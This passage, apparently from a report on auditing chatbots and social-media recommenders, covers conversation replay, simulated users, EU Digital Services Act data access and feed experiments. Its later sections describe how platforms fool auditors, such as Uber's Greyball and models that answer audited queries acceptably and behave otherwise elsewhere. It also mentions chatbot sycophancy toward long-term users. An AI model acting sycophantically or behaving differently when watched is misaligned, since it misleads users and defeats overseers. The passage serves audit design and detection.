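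A replayed conversation cannot show how the person would have answered the new reply. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job, the old model encourages them, and they ask for help with a resignation letter. In the replay, the new model receives the request for a letter. But it might have advised caution at the start, and then the person might never have asked for one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated further turns in preliminary tests. That is useful for estimating overall rates, but harms that build up between a user and a chatbot could still go unnoticed.

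Replay also misses whatever the sample leaves out. OpenAI excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not let it use their data to improve models. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear even in a sample of 1 million.

Outside auditors seldom have such records, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers donated in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is useful to outsiders but poorly suited to studying history and memory. Jain and colleagues note that it averages only 2.5 turns per user, and a transcript doesn't include any profile the chatbot may have stored about the person.

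### What the other designs give up

| Design | What it controls | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | The user's messages are real and the same for every model | The person's answer to the new reply |
| Fixed scripts | Every model receives exactly the same messages | Any reaction to what the model wrote |
| Fresh accounts | No earlier conversation or memory affects the answer | Everything that depends on long use |
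| Several user models | The result depends less on one simulator's habits | Protection against errors that all simulators share |

Fixed scripts work best when the next message makes sense after any reply, which is why tests of sycophancy often use "Are you sure?" If the script continues "Thanks, I'll do that" after the model has advised against the user's plan, the auditor ends up measuring how the model responds to a confused user.

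Fresh accounts are suitable for auditing what new users see, but the memory-profile results suggest that audits using them can badly understate sycophancy toward people who have used a chatbot for months.

Simulating users with several models shows whether a result depends on one of them, but the models can give similar results that are all wrong. In an invented example, an agent succeeds with 64% of real customers and with 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% and 78% of customers played by five different models. The simulated average is 74%, which is 10 points too high, even though its standard error is only 1.4 points. Because all five simulators are too cooperative, adding more like them would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 64%.

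Only tests with people can reveal a shared error of this kind. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for the full set of tasks and people for a smaller set that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard tasks. The auditor can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

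## The EU Digital Services Act: evidence from what ordinary users are shown

OpenAI could replay real conversations because it held the records. Outside auditors rarely hold such records, but the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some auditors a legal right to request them. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. Before then, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers either depended on a platform's cooperation or worked in a legal grey zone and risked retaliation from the platform. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that platforms have been restricting access further to stop competitors from training AI models on their data.

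The strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify, and in August 2026 it added Roblox and Reddit as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's wellbeing. To check whether they have done so, an auditor needs to know what their users see.

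### What the Act lets outsiders see

The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, contains several routes to that evidence.

| Provision | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | An independent auditing firm, at the company's expense | All relevant data and premises, at least once a year |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Data that anyone can see on the platform |
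| Article 40(4) | "Vetted" researchers from research organisations | Non-public data for one approved project |
| Article 69 | The Commission | Inspections, copies of records and explanations of algorithms |
| Article 72 | The Commission | Access to databases and algorithms, and orders to keep documents |

The annual auditors have the best access in principle. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) write in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that companies must give these auditors access to their algorithmic systems, including testing environments. But Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) write in *The DSA's Blind Spot* that the audit firms have mostly used methods from financial and IT auditing. Such methods can establish that a company has a procedure for assessing risks, but not what its feed shows a teenager who has lingered on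 fifty sad videos.

In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses an audit to legitimise its practices. They proposed turning each broad risk into a testable scenario, such as a recommender exposing a young adult in a personal crisis to excessive self-harm content. A test account can simulate that young adult, but finding out how many real young adults have the same experience requires users' records.

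Public data are of limited help with this. A video's view count shows how often people saw it, but not who they were or whether the recommender had chosen it for them. Non-public data are much more useful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for vetted researchers, lists examples of what they can request:

- profile information and individual histories of what people saw and how they reacted
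- the data that a platform uses to personalise recommendations
- the results of A/B tests
- records of changes to content moderation systems.

The first item supplies both inputs to A(S, H) for real people, and the content that the algorithm A selected for them. A random sample of these histories would give the average that test accounts can't provide.

A fully contested data request could take about 33 weeks to settle, even without the extensions that the rules allow. A national regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the company a request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator has 15 days to reply. If the company still disagrees, it can propose mediation, which can add another 65 working days if the regulator accepts. The platform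 may change its recommender before the request is settled, so researchers need to ask for data from a fixed past period.

The Commission doesn't have to go through this procedure. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information or refusing an inspection, and up to 6% for breaking the Act's main rules. Articles 40, 69 and 72 refer to data, documents and explanations, but do not expressly mention ordering a company to run a new randomised experiment.

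### Access and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The procedure for vetted researchers took effect at the end of October 2025. Many requests go through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because several of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

The best-known disputes have concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain this data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's compliance plan, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has announced it will join the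 challenge. Since even access to public posts is disputed, researchers are unlikely to get quick access to private viewing histories.

The European Commission's investigations give some idea of what evidence the Act could produce. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commission states that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Test accounts could never produce such a total. But to work out how often an ordinary user sees a scam advertisement, one would also need the total number of advertising impressions and the distribution of scam impressions across users.

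A month earlier, the Commission had told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

### Donated data and the people who donate

Users can donate recordings from a browser extension or data they have requested under the GDPR, so researchers don't have to wait for a platform. Panigutti and colleagues value the authenticity of such data but warn of sampling bias, because volunteers may differ from other users.

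Suppose one user in ten is a heavy user, and topic X makes up 20% of a heavy user's feed but 2% of anyone else's. The average across all users is then 3.8%. If heavy users are three times as likely to donate their feeds, they will make up a quarter of the donors, and topic X will average 6.5% of the donated feeds. That estimate is more than two-thirds too high, even though no auditor has influenced these feeds.

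If researchers know how common heavy users are, they can correct this error by giving each heavy user's data less weight. The correction fails when the decision to donate depends on what the user watches. People who watch a lot of self-harm videos may not want a university to know, and they may spend no more time on the app than other users. Random samples from the platform's records would avoid this problem because users wouldn't have to volunteer.

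Both collection methods also have gaps. An extension usually works only in a desktop browser, but many people mainly use the phone app. A downloaded viewing history often leaves out recommendations that the person ignored. Neither method shows what the same person would have received from a different feed.

### Experiments on real users

A platform can answer that last question by assigning its users at random to different feeds. In 2016 Twitter began keeping a random group of accounts on a chronological feed, and by 2020 the group contained nearly two million daily active accounts. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) used it in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to study tweets by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020. They compared the share of accounts that the tweets reached in each group:

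amplification = reach with the personalised feed / reach with the chronological feed − 1

If a party's tweets reach 3% of the accounts with personalised feeds and 2% of those with chronological feeds, the amplification is 50%. In six of the seven countries, the personalised feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain they were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

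This is much stronger evidence about ordinary users than any audit with test accounts, because the follow lists and habits belonged to real people and Twitter assigned the feeds at random. But the algorithm also influenced what the control group saw. If someone retweeted a politician's tweet from their personalised feed, the retweet could appear in a follower's chronological feed. The experiment also did not explain why the right gained more. Most of the authors worked for Twitter, and outsiders could not repeat the analysis from the raw records.

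Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) had more independence in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, a study of Facebook and Instagram. University researchers worked with Meta and randomly moved consenting users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change significantly.

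The finding about untrustworthy sources led to a dispute. Around the election, Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes had reduced misinformation in the feeds of the control group, which kept the standard algorithm. Readers could then wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm limits misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

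As a hypothetical example, suppose untrustworthy sources normally make up 4.5% of the algorithmic feed and 4% of the chronological one, so the algorithm slightly increases their share. Emergency measures then cut the algorithmic figure to 3%. An experiment run at that time would correctly find 3% in the algorithmic feed and 4% in the chronological one, and the algorithm would appear to reduce the share of untrustworthy sources.

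The random assignment was sound, so the result holds for the feed Facebook ran during those months, but it may not hold for the feed at other times. The auditor's behaviour did not cause this error, but the company controlled the baseline and could change it during the study. Researchers who request A/B test results under the Act should therefore also request a dated list of every change to either version.

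### Trusting the company's records

A log of ordinary users' feeds contains no searches, likes or pauses by an auditor, so the auditor's behaviour does not contaminate it. But the auditor has to trust the company that kept the log. The company decides how much of a post must be on screen before it counts as seen, which accounts to include and how long to keep the data. It may also decide which posts count as harmful.

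A platform's data can contain large errors that nobody intended. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to outside researchers left out the users whose political leanings it could not identify, about half of its American users. The omission came to light after an Italian researcher noticed that the data did not match a report the company had published.

Donated feeds can provide that second source. If 500 people donate recordings of their screens, an auditor can look up the same people in the platform's log and check whether it contains the same posts. The donors need not be typical users, because the auditor is using their recordings to test the log, not to estimate an average. Once the log has passed this check, the auditor can use it to calculate the average.

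### Posing as a minor on TikTok

Users' records are less useful for testing whether a platform complies with a particular legal duty. Article 28(2) of the Act bans platforms from showing someone ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict traits such as their interests, when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. Solarova and colleagues tested compliance on TikTok with pairs of accounts that had the same gender and interest. One account's birth date gave an age of 16 or 17, and the other's gave an age of 20 or 21.

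The accounts connected through Germany in December 2025. After a day of seeding, each spent an hour a day on the For You feed for ten days, at the same time as its partner. GPT-4.1 controlled them using the same rules as in Pecher and colleagues' audit. A second model later examined three frames from each video to identify advertising. It classified the type of ad correctly in about nine in ten of the videos that the researchers checked by hand.

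They dropped the fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because both the model and the human annotators had difficulty with its videos. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The table separates formal ads, which TikTok is paid to show, from other commercial videos, in which a creator promotes a product or a brand promotes itself. Most of these other commercial videos had no label.

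| Account | Formal ads | Matching the interest | Other commercial videos | Matching the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | – | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

To measure profiling, Solarova and colleagues took the share of ads that matched an account's interest and subtracted a baseline, the share on the same topic among ads shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 91.9% of other commercial videos were about beauty, against a baseline of 5.6%, so the effect was 86.3 percentage points. The effect for each of the three minors was between 84 and 93 points. They conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28(2), but that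 the Act defines advertisements too narrowly, because it covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote.

The evidence of compliance is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The three minors received only 28 formal ads. Gaming was the subject of 3 of the 7 shown to the gaming account and 2 of the 21 shown to the other two minors. This difference is significant under the paper's own test, but an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The paper reasonably does not rely on so few ads, but seven ads are also too few to rule out profiling. The difference in volume, 28 formal ads for minors and 515 for adults, is better evidence that TikTok treats the groups differently, although in the beauty pair the minor received more formal ads than the adult.

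The finding about other commercial videos is stronger, but it needs a comparison with the topics of the non-commercial videos. An account that engages with every beauty video will soon have a feed full of them, and some will promote products. If 90% of all its videos were about beauty, a figure of 92% for the commercial ones would not indicate that TikTok targets advertising in particular. The paper's legal argument holds either way, because the recommender has still used a minor's inferred interests to select commercial content.

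The authors also say that the effects for minors were five to eight times as large as those for adults, but they are comparing other commercial videos for minors with formal ads for adults. For other commercial videos alone, the effects for adults were 60 to 87 points, not far below those for minors.

### Why pretending can be enough

The accounts' single-minded behaviour would make them a poor basis for estimating how many such videos German teenagers see. It matters much less in a test of compliance with Article 28(2), because a platform owes that duty to every user it knows to be a minor, including one who likes every beauty video. The same reasoning applies to the résumé test. An employer may not reject Lakisha because of her race, however unusual her résumé is, so the tester doesn't need to know how many applicants resemble her.

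Posing as the protected user works if three conditions hold. The platform must have the information that triggers the duty, which here was a birth date. The account must give the platform something to profile, since an inactive account could receive untargeted ads simply because the platform has no data on it. And the auditor needs a control to distinguish profiling from coincidence. Clear profiling of one such account would be evidence of a breach, but a finding of no profiling applies only to the ages, interests and weeks that the auditor tested.

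The method cannot cover minors who register with a false adult birth date. Their case depends on what the platform had inferred about their age, and that information is in its internal records.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which auditors can check with test accounts. An auditor could give two accounts opposite histories, switch both to this version and measure how much their feeds differ. If they differed by more than the feeds of two identical accounts, the supposedly unprofiled version would still be using the history.

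### Test accounts that the platform knows about

Most platforms forbid fake accounts. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) permits them for research on systemic risks, but that provision only gives researchers access to "publicly accessible" data. It is debatable whether this includes a personalised feed shown to a fake account posing as a teenager. Explicit permission would protect researchers, but it would raise the question of whether platforms should know which accounts belong to researchers.

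A company that knows which users are auditors can treat them differently. Uber did this to city officials with a program called Greyball, which the *New York Times* revealed in 2017. The program identified officials who were trying to catch unauthorised drivers and showed them a version of the app with imaginary cars. A company's testing environment has a similar weakness. It can show how a piece of software responds to a given user history, but the auditor still has to confirm that the public gets the same software.

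If the platform doesn't know that the accounts belong to an audit, it may ban them, as TikTok did during one audit, or learn from their activity as if it came from real users. Solarova and colleagues kept the number of bots small because the bots could raise a video's view and like counts.

Research on manipulated audits has mostly studied simpler systems than feeds, such as programs that approve or reject applications. Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, considered a platform that can change its model after an audit as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing the questions protects the auditor better than choosing them at random. The platform can make such a model give acceptable answers in the audited cases and whatever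 answers the platform prefers in all others.

The auditor therefore needs information from outside the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2025) shows that an auditor who already knows some of the correct answers can detect manipulation, but not if those answers come from a public dataset, because the platform can consult it too. *On the Relevance of APIs Facing Fairwashed Audits* (Garcia Bourrée et al., 2023) proposes comparing the answers a platform gives through its official interface for regulators with data scraped from the pages ordinary users see. If the platform improves only the official answers, the two sets will conflict. This works only if the auditor knows how closely honest answers from the two sources should agree.

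### Checking test accounts against real users

An auditor could apply the same idea to feeds by creating eight similar accounts, choosing four at random and disclosing only those to the platform. A regulator or other third party would hold the sealed list of the other four. If all eight follow the same policy and the disclosed accounts receive markedly less harmful content, the platform has probably treated them differently. The permutation test from the advertising experiments applies directly, with 70 ways to choose the four. The secret accounts need separate connections and varied schedules, or the platform could find them by their resemblance to the disclosed ones.

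After the test, the auditor can reveal the remaining secret accounts so that the company can delete their reactions from its training data and check its own records of what the accounts did. If the company bans a secret account during the test, the third party can ask the company to restore it, but the auditor should then count that account as disclosed.

Auditors can also use logged data to check whether a platform treats test accounts differently from real users. For each test account, the auditor asks for the feeds of 19 real users with the same age, region and length of membership, and with similar recent viewing. If the platform treats them all alike, the test account has a one in 20 chance of having the least harmful feed in its group, ignoring ties. With ten test accounts in separate groups, the probability that three or more have the least harmful feed is about 1.2%.

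A low rank could also have an innocent cause, because a bot that skips every irrelevant video within two seconds behaves differently from people who watched similar videos at a human pace. Bots that replay a consenting person's history, like the counterfactual bots on YouTube, would make the comparison fairer. The auditor would also need some donated feeds from real users in each group, because a company willing to clean up the feeds of test accounts could also clean up the logs.
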